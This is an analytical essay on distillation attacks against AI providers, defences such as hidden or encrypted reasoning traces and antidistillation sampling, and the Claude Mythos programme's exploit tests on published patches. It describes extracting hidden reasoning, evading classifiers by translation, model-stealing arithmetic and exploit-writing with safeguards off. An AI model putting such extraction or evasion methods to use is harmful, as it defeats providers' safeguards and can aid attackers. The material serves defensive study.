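China's embassy called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the Ministry of Commerce replied to the agencies on 9 September, saying that their claims had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The point about distillation is true, but it doesn't answer the charge, which concerns fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment for Johnson's article, which includes no reply.

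Some researchers outside the Chinese companies are also sceptical of the claims about Kimi K3, Moonshot's new model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers criticised the lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The agencies later wrote that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and people were already arguing about K3 by 23 July. Six weeks is long enough to fine-tune a model on another model's answers, but Fable 5 can't have been the source of everything K3 learned in its main training.

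The accusers disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress distillation explains. The agencies call it the critical core of Chinese development, whereas Anthropic says that the accused companies' advances depend on it "in significant part". *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the American security think tank CNAS, treats distillation as a national security threat but says that China's talent, energy and data give its developers the resources to rival American ones. It presents distillation as one of several ways around a shortage of computing power, along with smuggling chips and using foreign hardware remotely.

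This last point matters to Anthropic, which supports American controls on chip exports. The controls look less effective if Chinese companies caught up through better engineering. But the case for them is stronger if those companies caught up by copying American models and need advanced chips to copy at scale. Anthropic makes this second argument, which could be right but also suits its policy position and its business.

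The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation affected the accused companies' models. Sixteen million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would come to 16 billion tokens, while large models learn from trillions during their main training. But a small amount of well-chosen material late in training can change a model a lot, as the chemistry results suggest. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the accused companies can do.

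### Lost sales and lost safeguards

American companies make a commercial complaint and a safety claim about distillation, often in the same paragraph. The commercial complaint is that a competitor gets the results of expensive research for very little. Computer Weekly quotes OpenAI's warning to lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work, and Google calls distillation theft of intellectual property.

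Anthropic considers illicitly distilled models unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using Claude for bioweapons or cyberattacks. This is plausible because a model learns to refuse dangerous requests from examples of refusals, and a distiller who collects only useful answers won't have many of those. The classifiers that screen Claude's inputs and outputs are separate programs, so training on Claude's answers would not copy them.

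Still, the developer of the new model can train it to refuse and add classifiers. Anthropic predicts that distillers won't do this, or won't do it well, but its announcement contains no measurements of how the accused companies' models respond to dangerous requests. Open weights are a more certain problem, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals, like those of the Llama model in the chemistry experiment, whether or not its developer copied another company's model. Distillation adds to the danger if it gives developers a skill they couldn't have built themselves, or gives it to them much sooner.

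The reported campaigns also mostly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, which American companies sell to any eligible customer, so the 16 million exchanges shouldn't all be counted as leaks of a restricted capability. There is still reason for concern about safety, because those skills overlap with finding security flaws.

The commercial and safety complaints have different remedies. Paying Anthropic for a licence to train on Claude's answers would resolve the commercial complaint against DeepSeek but not the safety worry. If DeepSeek copied Claude's refusals as carefully as its coding, the safety worry would shrink, but Anthropic would still have lost the sales.

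American technology companies are divided on this. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate model development with unauthorised data collection. Caixin Global reports that the signatories preferred targeted legal and commercial remedies to sweeping restrictions. They have commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips and Meta releases open models. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, sympathises with the government's aim but doubts that its plan will worry Chinese AI companies much.

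### Giving suspected distillers worse answers

When a provider closes a suspected distiller's account, the owner learns of the detection and can open another. NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. According to SecureWorld, the suggested changes include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. The provider wouldn't tell the account holder about the changes, but the agencies say that safety researchers and outside evaluators should be told.

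A customer who receives one of these changes by mistake loses little if the answer is still correct and only the route to it or the style differs. But if the change makes the reasoning shallower, the customer gets a worse answer than they paid for, and it may be wrong.

Even a good detector would wrongly flag many honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 20,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest accounts. If the provider alters the answers for every flagged account, it affects 18,000 distillers and 9,800 honest customers, so more than a third of the affected accounts are honest. These figures are invented, but honest accounts will normally far outnumber distillers' accounts, so even a small error rate produces many mistakes.

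An honest customer who loses an account can appeal, but one who is secretly given worse answers will probably blame the model or not notice. Heavy users are most at risk, because high volume and repeated templates are among the signs of distillation. Now that the agencies have published the advice, heavy users might reasonably wonder whether they are getting the model they pay for. A research group that hasn't identified itself to the provider could unknowingly publish measurements of a degraded model that ordinary customers never see.

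Distillers may also be better than honest customers at noticing altered answers. The agencies report that the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect countermeasures. A distiller with several routes to the same model can send the same question through all of them and drop any route that returns worse answers, which a small business with one account can't do. SecureWorld's account of the advisory includes no estimate of how much altered answers would reduce what a distilled model learns.

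For a permitted product, the harm reaches people who don't deal with the provider. If the provider mistook the scanner firm for a distiller and reduced the model's reasoning, the reports might look the same but miss more flaws. The shopkeeper would see "no flaws found" and leave the website unchanged.

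## Giving the answer without the probabilities or the reasoning

A provider that doesn't want to guess which customers are distillers can return less detail to every customer. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and many models also write a reasoning trace before the final answer. The provider can withhold both and release only the answer. In declassification terms, this is a rule about what to release. How well it protects the model depends on what a distiller could have learned from the withheld detail, and on how much of that detail they can infer from the answer.

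### Copying a model from its probabilities

Researchers first showed the danger on much simpler models. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues described in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* how to copy a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns several inputs into the probability of a "yes". Suppose a bank uses one to approve loans, with a customer's income as x₁ and savings as x₂, both on some convenient scale. The probability p of approval satisfies

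ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

The bank keeps w₁, w₂ and b secret. But anyone who can choose the inputs and see p can calculate the left-hand side, so each query gives one linear equation in the three unknowns. Three queries are enough:

| x₁ | x₂ | Probability returned | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | b = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.378 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

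The solution is b = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries recover it exactly, as long as the service doesn't round its probabilities too much.

If the bank returns only "approve" or "refuse", nobody can recover the probabilities, because doubling all three secret numbers would change every probability except 0.5 and leave every decision the same. But an outsider can find the line that separates approvals from refusals. With no savings, the decision changes at x₁ = 0.5, and with no income it changes at x₂ = 2. Those two points determine the line, and the outsider can locate each to within about a thousandth of the range searched using ten queries. The copy takes about 20 queries instead of three, and it makes nearly all the same decisions. Tramèr and colleagues also found that leaving out the probabilities didn't prevent useful copies.

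Language models have far too many weights for anyone to solve for them all like this, but part of one can still leak. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two models that OpenAI was selling. This layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × internal numbers.

W is a table with one row per token and h columns, so every list of scores the model can produce is a mixture of the same h columns. If h were 2, any third list would be a mixture of the first two, as long as neither of those was a multiple of the other. The researchers collected lists until every new one was a mixture of those they already had, and the number of lists needed to make all the others was h. They could then calculate W, apart from a choice of coordinates that can't be determined from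 the scores. This cost under $20 for models with h of 1,024 and 2,048. W is only one layer, which isn't enough to run the model, but OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

Probabilities are also good training material. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, while the full list of probabilities at that step, at 16 bits each, can carry up to 1.6 million. In Dubiński and colleagues' work, a student model learned part of an arbitrary function from its teacher's probabilities but only the answer format from the teacher's text. Savani, Trockman and colleagues observe in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) that the risk of distillation gives providers a reason to hide token probabilities, summarise reasoning traces and restrict customers in other ways.

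### Why the hidden reasoning still goes to the customer

The answer to a hard programming question contains the finished fix. The model's reasoning trace may also contain the wrong ideas it considered and how it ruled them out, which is useful to someone training another model to do the same. Moonshot, one of the companies accused of running distillation campaigns, later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, according to Anthropic.

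Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer send the trace as readable text. The customer gets an encrypted block that contains the full trace and, at most, a readable summary. The API doesn't keep earlier requests, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation again with each new message. Including the block means the model doesn't have to work out the same things again. As Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, providers avoid storing every trace by having the customer keep the block and send it back. Encryption also lets the provider reject a block that the customer has altered.

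### How much a summary holds back

Anthropic and OpenAI have each compared students trained on summaries with students trained on full traces. Anthropic used traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) by Xu Chao (许超) of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). OpenAI started both of its students from the same model, and their teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, working on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI tested the students before and after a small amount of reinforcement learning, according to 日本時事新聞.

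| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Anthropic) | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning (OpenAI) | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Full traces taught more in every row, but the table doesn't show how much protection the summaries gave. That depends on the student's score before training, which neither news report includes. If Anthropic's student started at s percent, the summaries removed this share of the benefit of training on full traces:

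8.6 / (80.4 − s).

The same 8.6 points could mean strong or weak protection, depending on s. The summaries removed 83% of the gain if s was 70, 42% if it was 60, and only 21% if it was 40.

OpenAI's scores in the table come from students allowed to reason for up to about 520,000 tokens, by a weighted count. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning was reversed, with the student trained on summaries scoring 18.0% and the one trained on full traces scoring 13.6%. Perhaps full traces teach a student to reason at length, which doesn't help if it has to stop early. OpenAI still concludes that protecting traces limits the transfer of skills, and says it will repeat the test with other students and training methods.

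### Practice after copying

Reinforcement learning changed OpenAI's scores a great deal. On SEC-bench Pro, the score of the student trained on summaries rose from 1.5% to 30.6%. A distiller with enough computing power would presumably also use reinforcement learning, but most tests of defences stop before that step. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that stopping there makes the defences look better than they are.

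In one set of experiments, copying another model's outputs (distillation) increased the number of problems a student model could solve at least once in many attempts, while practice (reinforcement learning) made it solve them more reliably. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so the student has to succeed occasionally to learn from it. If the student solves a problem in 2% of attempts, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of including a success. If it solves the problem in 0.01% of attempts, the chance is below 1%. Copied traces therefore don't have to be very good, as long as they make the student succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further.

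They applied this to summaries. A weak model expanded each summary and final answer into a plausible full trace, and the student trained on the result. The expanded trace had to show the student a way to solve the problem, but it didn't have to match the hidden trace. At first, this student did worse than one trained on the real traces. After reinforcement learning, the gap had essentially disappeared on two sets of hard mathematics problems, though the expanded traces sometimes made students forget more of what they knew about easier problems.

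The results were similar with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The team also tried Gemini Flash 3.6, but had no full traces from that model for comparison.

OpenAI's gaps remained after reinforcement learning, narrowing from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro and widening from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning and apparently trained its student on the summaries as they were. Javaheri and colleagues expanded their summaries first, but they tested only mathematics, on students with at most 3 billion weights. Their result is a good reason not to rely on summaries alone, but it doesn't show that summaries are useless for protecting a skill like finding security flaws.

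### Binding the reasoning to its conversation

Showing only a summary of a model's reasoning offers no protection if people can still read the full trace. In 2026, Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Providers have since made several fixes.

Anthropic calls one of them preserved thinking. Its API now checks that each encrypted block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything before the block has changed. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the check is there because distillers commonly alter the earlier part of a conversation to get at the reasoning. This is the problem of robust declassification again, since the customer could influence what the system released.

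Another check ties a block to the account that created it. If a different account sends the block, the API processes the request without it. The exception is when the two accounts are linked, as accounts in the same organisation usually are. This stops a distiller from moving collected conversations to a new account after a ban. It also protects customers who share a conversation without realising that the encrypted reasoning contains private information.

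Preserved thinking applies to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation abuse among new accounts. A distiller who buys or steals an older account would avoid this protection on those four models.

OpenAI made a similar change in GPT-6.2 Astra. If someone edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that came after that message. Both companies also restrict which older models can read a newer model's reasoning, so that an older model with weaker protection can't reveal it.

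Binding a block doesn't stop someone from asking the model to reveal its reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests while still giving ordinary explanations, and uses classifiers to check inputs and outputs. The output check also covers the values a model passes to outside tools, because a check on the answer alone would miss reasoning hidden there. Anthropic's two-stage classifier has blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language, since a filter that looked only for exact copies wouldn't catch the translation.

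Anthropic also makes repeated extraction attempts harder and more expensive. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September 2026, the company has again charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, provided the safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. At that rate, an honest firm sending 100,000 requests a month would pay for at most about 100 blocked by mistake. A distiller who succeeds once in 50 attempts would pay for 49 failed attempts for each reasoning trace obtained.

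### What the reported reductions mean

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company describing this as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning tokens distillers extract. The figure concerns Anthropic's own platform and wouldn't include extraction by methods the company doesn't recognise.

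A small amount of remaining reasoning can also be enough to teach a narrow skill. If a distiller used to collect a billion tokens of reasoning, a 99% reduction would leave 10 million, which is within the 7 to 14 million range of the training sets in the chemistry experiment. The same reduction would hinder someone trying to copy Claude's general ability much more.

OpenAI's figures come from an internal test in which six kinds of attacking model adapted their approach to the target's replies, using only information available to an outside customer:

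| What the attack tries to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier answer | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning behind the current answer | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The columns differ in both the model and the defences, so the test can't separate their effects. Still, the drop in the success rate is very large. July's campaign against OpenAI peaked at 16,000 suspicious prompts in two days. If each prompt were one attempt to extract earlier reasoning, the old success rate would yield 8,640 traces and the new one 32. Real attackers may succeed more or less often than those in OpenAI's test.

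### What developers and providers give up

Preserved thinking causes the most trouble for developers who edit conversations for good reasons. Suppose the scanner firm's agent spends 40 turns on a large program, and the firm's software replaces the first 30 with a short summary to save money. The history no longer matches the encrypted blocks in the last ten turns, so Anthropic's API returns an error. The firm can drop those blocks, but the model then continues without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens. Anthropic recommends dropping the blocks only as a stopgap.

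Both companies offer tools that shorten a conversation while keeping the recent reasoning, so the firm can mostly solve the problem by rewriting part of its software. Anthropic points out that an unchanged history also lets the API reuse earlier processing, which makes requests cheaper and faster. 日本時事新聞 reports that developers using OpenAI's models may face higher costs, longer waits and sometimes worse answers if they keep editing histories.

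Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to monitor the model. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that people who pay for reasoning tokens need to read them because a trace is often the first sign that an autonomous agent is going wrong, though he accepts that traces aren't completely reliable. A summary still lets customers see some of the reasoning, but it may omit a detail that would have worried an engineer. This matters more to someone supervising an agent with access to a company's servers than to someone asking for a recipe.

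Anthropic says the measures have also cost it "meaningful" revenue, because it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. Xu reports that Anthropic complains the industry's incentives discourage such defences, which are expensive and turn away paying customers. A distiller who finds Claude well protected can move to a competitor's model, so Anthropic wants other companies to adopt similar defences.

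### Traces that are readable but teach badly

A provider wouldn't have to hide its model's reasoning traces if they were useful to readers but useless for training. Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling to achieve this by changing which tokens the model chooses.

The provider doesn't know what student a distiller will train, so it uses a small open model as a stand-in. It works out which slight change to the stand-in's weights would make it worse at a task such as mathematics, and saves a second copy with that change. It then compares the two copies at every token. If q(t) is the original copy's probability for token t, q′(t) is the worsened copy's and ε is the size of the change, the token's score is

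Δ(t) = [log q′(t) − log q(t)] / ε.

A high score means that learning to produce this token would tend to push a student in the harmful direction. The provider's model, whose own probability for the token is p(t), then chooses tokens with probability proportional to

exp(log p(t) / τ + λΔ(t)).

Here τ is the usual setting for how random the choice is, and λ sets how strong the defence is. Suppose τ is 1 and the model would normally choose between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.7 for the second, the second word's probability rises from 40% to 57%. A word that started at 0.1% would still be well below 1% with the same bonus, so the text should remain plausible.

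In one test, the teacher still answered 70% of problems correctly, while its traces left students worse at mathematics than before they trained on them. Making the teacher's choices more random would have done this much damage only if the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. The method also worked when the student and the stand-in came from different model families. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by about 20%.

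That ratio is good for a defence but bad for customers, who all receive the weakened answers. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% relative loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept. They tested three strengths of the defence, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three made the student worse at first. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions almost caught up with one trained on untouched traces, and they did better than one trained without any traces. Only the strongest version caused lasting damage, mainly because it made the teacher very bad.

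A distiller can also choose what to train on. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), antidistillation sampling became substantially less effective when a student gave more weight to the traces that taught it the most. *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that an attacker could check answers with outside tools and discard the poisoned ones. It tested only attackers who don't adapt, so it treats its measurements as upper limits on the protection these defences give.

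A trace can also lead to the right answer and still be unreadable. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found defended models that answered correctly after reasoning full of meaningless tokens or mixed languages. A test that counts only correct answers would miss this damage, even though a customer couldn't follow the reasoning. Visible damage also warns the distiller. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to avoid this by altering only the few sentences on which the rest of the reasoning depends most, and finds that student models still learn less.

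Rewriting the finished trace may keep it more useful to readers. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) remove the model's remarks to itself and reorder its intermediate conclusions. Readers still get the information, but student models of several sizes and types learned less from the rewritten traces. However, *The Distillation Game* notes that the method hasn't been tested against a student that chooses its training material by how much it learns.

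If the trace still contains all the information, a distiller could try having another model rewrite it in a normal style. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) found that its style changes survived DIPPER, a 2023 tool that rewords and reorders whole paragraphs, but distillers now have much stronger models for rewriting text. Javaheri and colleagues expect defences based on subtle patterns to be fragile, like watermarks in generated text, because rephrasing the text often removes both.

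### What final answers still teach

A model can learn a lot from another model's answers even without the reasoning trace. In the chemistry experiment, Llama closed 38.8% of the gap by training only on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which didn't write a separate trace. However, those answers were long explanations that included much of the reasoning.

Final answers can serve as an answer key even without the reasoning behind them. DistillGuard suggests that a student model could learn to write its own reasoning using correct final answers as a guide. For example, the student could attempt each problem many times, and training could strengthen the attempts that end with the known answer. Ten thousand four-digit answers fit in about 17 kilobytes, but they would let a student practise on 10,000 problems.

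An answer key helps a student model learn only if the model sometimes succeeds by itself. The key adds little where the distiller can check results without the restricted model, for instance by running a program's tests. It is most valuable where checking is hard, such as deciding whether suspicious code is really exploitable. A student model can learn from grades in the same way. A grade from 1 to 5 carries at most 2.3 bits of information, yet DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude for grades to guide its own models' training.

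For some products, the provider can't separate the answer from the reasoning. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and Javaheri and colleagues note that removing steps would hurt the mathematician as much as someone trying to distill the model. They think it makes more sense to refuse a whole subject, as Anthropic does by blocking Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions. This reportedly stopped one attempt to copy the model's security skills, but a company approved to sell a code scanner needs answers on that subject.

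The scanner firm could still withhold the restricted model's probabilities and reasoning traces from its customers, few of whom would miss either. It could also shorten the explanations, though programmers often need them to judge whether a suggested fix is safe. A distiller would then need more reports to learn the same amount, but shorter reports wouldn't hinder the thief.

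## Claude Mythos and the patches its users publish

The code scanner is hypothetical, but Anthropic has faced a similar problem with Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 and kept it off general sale because it was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Approved users were meant to find and fix flaws in important software. A fix to a web browser has to reach everyone who uses the browser to be useful, so attackers can read it too.

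### Who received Mythos, and on what terms

Anthropic didn't train Mythos specifically for security work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes its skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which make a model better both at fixing flaws and at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack. An earlier public model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos, the model produced 181.

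Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organisations through a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use Mythos to scan their own systems and open-source software, and to run penetration tests, which simulate attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage. In June it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access once they each met its security requirements.

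Anthropic doesn't appear to have published its contracts with these organisations, so this account of the terms on sharing findings relies on its statements and press reports. Quartz (2026) reports that partners at first had to keep findings inside the programme. Anthropic said partners had asked for this because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. In May, under pressure from lawmakers, Anthropic let them share findings, tools, best practices and code with outsiders, including the public, if they follow the usual responsible disclosure rules. Some findings were already reaching smaller banks that had no access to Mythos.

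The terms for products came later, in August, when Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that partners would build Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into their security products. Customers use an interface made for one task and receive only the intended output, such as a list of suggested patches. They can't send Mythos their own requests. Anthropic has not published the detailed conditions for partners.

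Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, also began using Mythos 5. The product scans a business customer's code and returns each flaw's type, severity and a suggested fix, much like the invented scanner. Anthropic argues that direct access to a model is the riskiest case and that fixed outputs carry much less risk. That argument is reasonable for relay access, but a thief could still scan their own copy of an open-source program that other people run, as with the invented scanner.

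### Why a patch gives away the flaw

A patch replaces part of a program with a corrected version. Suppose an online shop's software has room for 64 characters in a customer's name, and a patch adds a line that rejects longer names. Even if the maintainers leave the flaw out of their release notes, anyone who compares the old code with the new can guess that long names caused a problem, and that shops without the patch still have it.

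Users can make the two versions of a program harder to compare by mixing the fix with hundreds of unrelated changes, or by releasing only compiled code, which computers can run but people struggle to read. But the versions still differ, because fixing the flaw requires changing the program, and that change reveals something about the flaw.

Software that only its owner runs doesn't have this problem. Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), mentions that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs across its critical systems. Where those systems run only on Cloudflare's servers, it can fix them without giving attackers two versions to compare. A bank in the programme used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which didn't require publishing anything. But when Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while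 testing Mythos, it had to send those fixes to everyone who uses it.

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that some computers still lack the patch for, and the delay before they get the patch is the patch gap. Attackers used to need time to work backwards from a patch to an attack. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 known flaws took at least a month to exploit.

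### How quickly models exploited 39 patches

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), published on 8 June, reports Anthropic's measurements of how much AI shortens that time. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview and several public Claude models, switching off the public models' safeguards.

The first test used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Each model received the code change, a severity rating and working copies of the old and new versions, with no internet access. It first had to write code that crashed the old version but not the new one, to show that it had found the flaw the patch fixed. It then had to turn a crash into an exploit that could read a secret file the program shouldn't be able to reach.

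The second test used 21 patches for the kernel, or core, of Microsoft Windows. Windows source code isn't public, so the models worked from the compiled programs, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a list of changes, and Microsoft's short public notices. In this test, an exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

The models had three attempts at each task. Opus 4.8 was the strongest public model in the tests:

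| Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash Firefox's old version (18 patches) | 14 | 11 |
| Write a working Firefox exploit | 8 | 2 |
| Crash Windows' old version (21 patches) | 18 | 15 |
| Gain full control of Windows | 8 | 0 |

Mythos produced its first Firefox crash in 12 minutes and its first exploit in just under an hour. It finished all eight Firefox exploits in about 12 hours. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 4.8 reached its first crash sooner, in eight minutes. But Mythos was more reliable in a separate test with 50 attempts per patch. It produced a crash on every attempt for seven of the 18 patches, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

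On Windows, Mythos produced its 18 crashes within six hours for about $2,200. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and Xiao and colleagues say Mythos would have finished them before a typical automatic update service had delivered the patches. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos caused a crash with 13 of them. Because Microsoft was rating the likelihood of exploits, these crashes are weaker evidence against its ratings than exploits would be.

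The tests were easier than a real attack in several ways. The Firefox component ran by itself, and an attack on the whole browser would normally need more steps. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker would also have to find vulnerable computers, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Still, writing the exploit used to be the step that depended most on scarce experts, and in these tests Mythos did it without human help.

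### Which number measures the leak

Mythos exploited 16 of the 39 patches (41%), which measures the danger from an attacker who has Mythos. An outside user has only the patch and whatever other model they can get, so it is more relevant to leakage that Opus 4.8 exploited 2 of the 39 (5%).

Even this isn't quite the leak, because a public model might find and exploit some flaws without the patch. For an attacker who uses a public model, the patch contributes

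success with the patch − success without it.

On Firefox, Opus 4.8 succeeded with 2 of 18 patches, so the patches raised its success rate by at most 11 percentage points. On Windows, they added nothing by this measure. Xiao and colleagues reported no comparison in which the models had only the old code, so the success rate without the patches is unknown.

A skilled attacker might gain more than these figures suggest. Opus 4.8 caused a crash with 26 of the 39 patches (67%). Xiao and colleagues consider causing a crash one of the hardest steps, so an expert might complete some exploits that the model couldn't.

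The researchers had turned the safeguards off, which most Claude customers can't do, though people who run open models can. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reports that some open-source models already find bugs about as well as Mythos. More than 100 security experts wrote to the American government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). That may be true of finding flaws, but Anthropic's tests, which didn't include other companies' models, show a large gap between its own models in writing exploits.

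Public models have also improved since June. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, the number of Firefox patches that led to a crash rose from 2 to 11, and Anthropic now sells Opus 5.5. The 5% figure is therefore probably too low for an attacker in December.

Both companies had also released all 39 patches before Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, so the tests do not cover patches that resulted from the programme. Flaws that only Mythos can find may be harder to exploit from a patch, or they may be easy to exploit once the patch shows where to look. To measure the leak from Mythos's own work, researchers would have to give public models the patches for flaws that partners found with it.

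### Coordinated disclosure as a rule about when

Security researchers already have a rule for releasing dangerous knowledge. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and normally gives them 90 days to fix it before making the flaw public. If a patch comes out sooner, the finder waits about another 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. The rule mainly covers timing, which is one of the four questions about release.

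Anthropic (2026) also maintains a public ledger with a hash of each finding. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the earlier entry. A detailed report is too long to guess, so the hash doesn't reveal the flaw. After telling the maintainers about a flaw, Anthropic adds severity ratings and the date of discovery to the entry. It adds the program's name and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends.

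The rule is weakest between the release of the patch and the publication of the details. Withholding the details protects users much less if a model can work them out from the code in an hour than it did when experts needed weeks. Open-source projects often reveal a patch before users can install it, because they develop their software in public. The Firefox patches in Anthropic's tests had been in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before users could install them. For one flaw, Mythos could have had an exploit ready 18 days before the patch was released.

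Mozilla has shortened this gap by moving its smaller updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Anthropic is also shortening its deadlines for flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Maintainers who are making progress can get a short extension, and Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

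In June, the security company VulnCheck noted that ten of Anthropic's findings were still unpublished after the 90-day limit. It also found apparently contradictory statements in the disclosure policy about when Anthropic would publish details.

### Publishing a patch or keeping quiet

By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers, and only 629 (about one in eight) had been patched, according to its dashboard. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but this average presumably leaves out flaws that nobody had patched yet.

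The patch count may be an underestimate, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found the small number of patches odd and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details others would need to check its claims. That secrecy is hard to avoid while thousands of flaws remain unpatched, and an attacker who stole Anthropic's unpublished reports would get a list of targets.

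Publishing a patch exposes people who haven't installed it, while keeping quiet leaves everyone exposed if an attacker finds the flaw independently. A rough calculation helps compare these risks. Suppose a million computers run a flawed program, and their owners install the patch at a steady rate over ten days. If attackers can exploit the patch almost immediately, an average of 500,000 computers are exposed over those ten days, for a total of 5 million computer-days.

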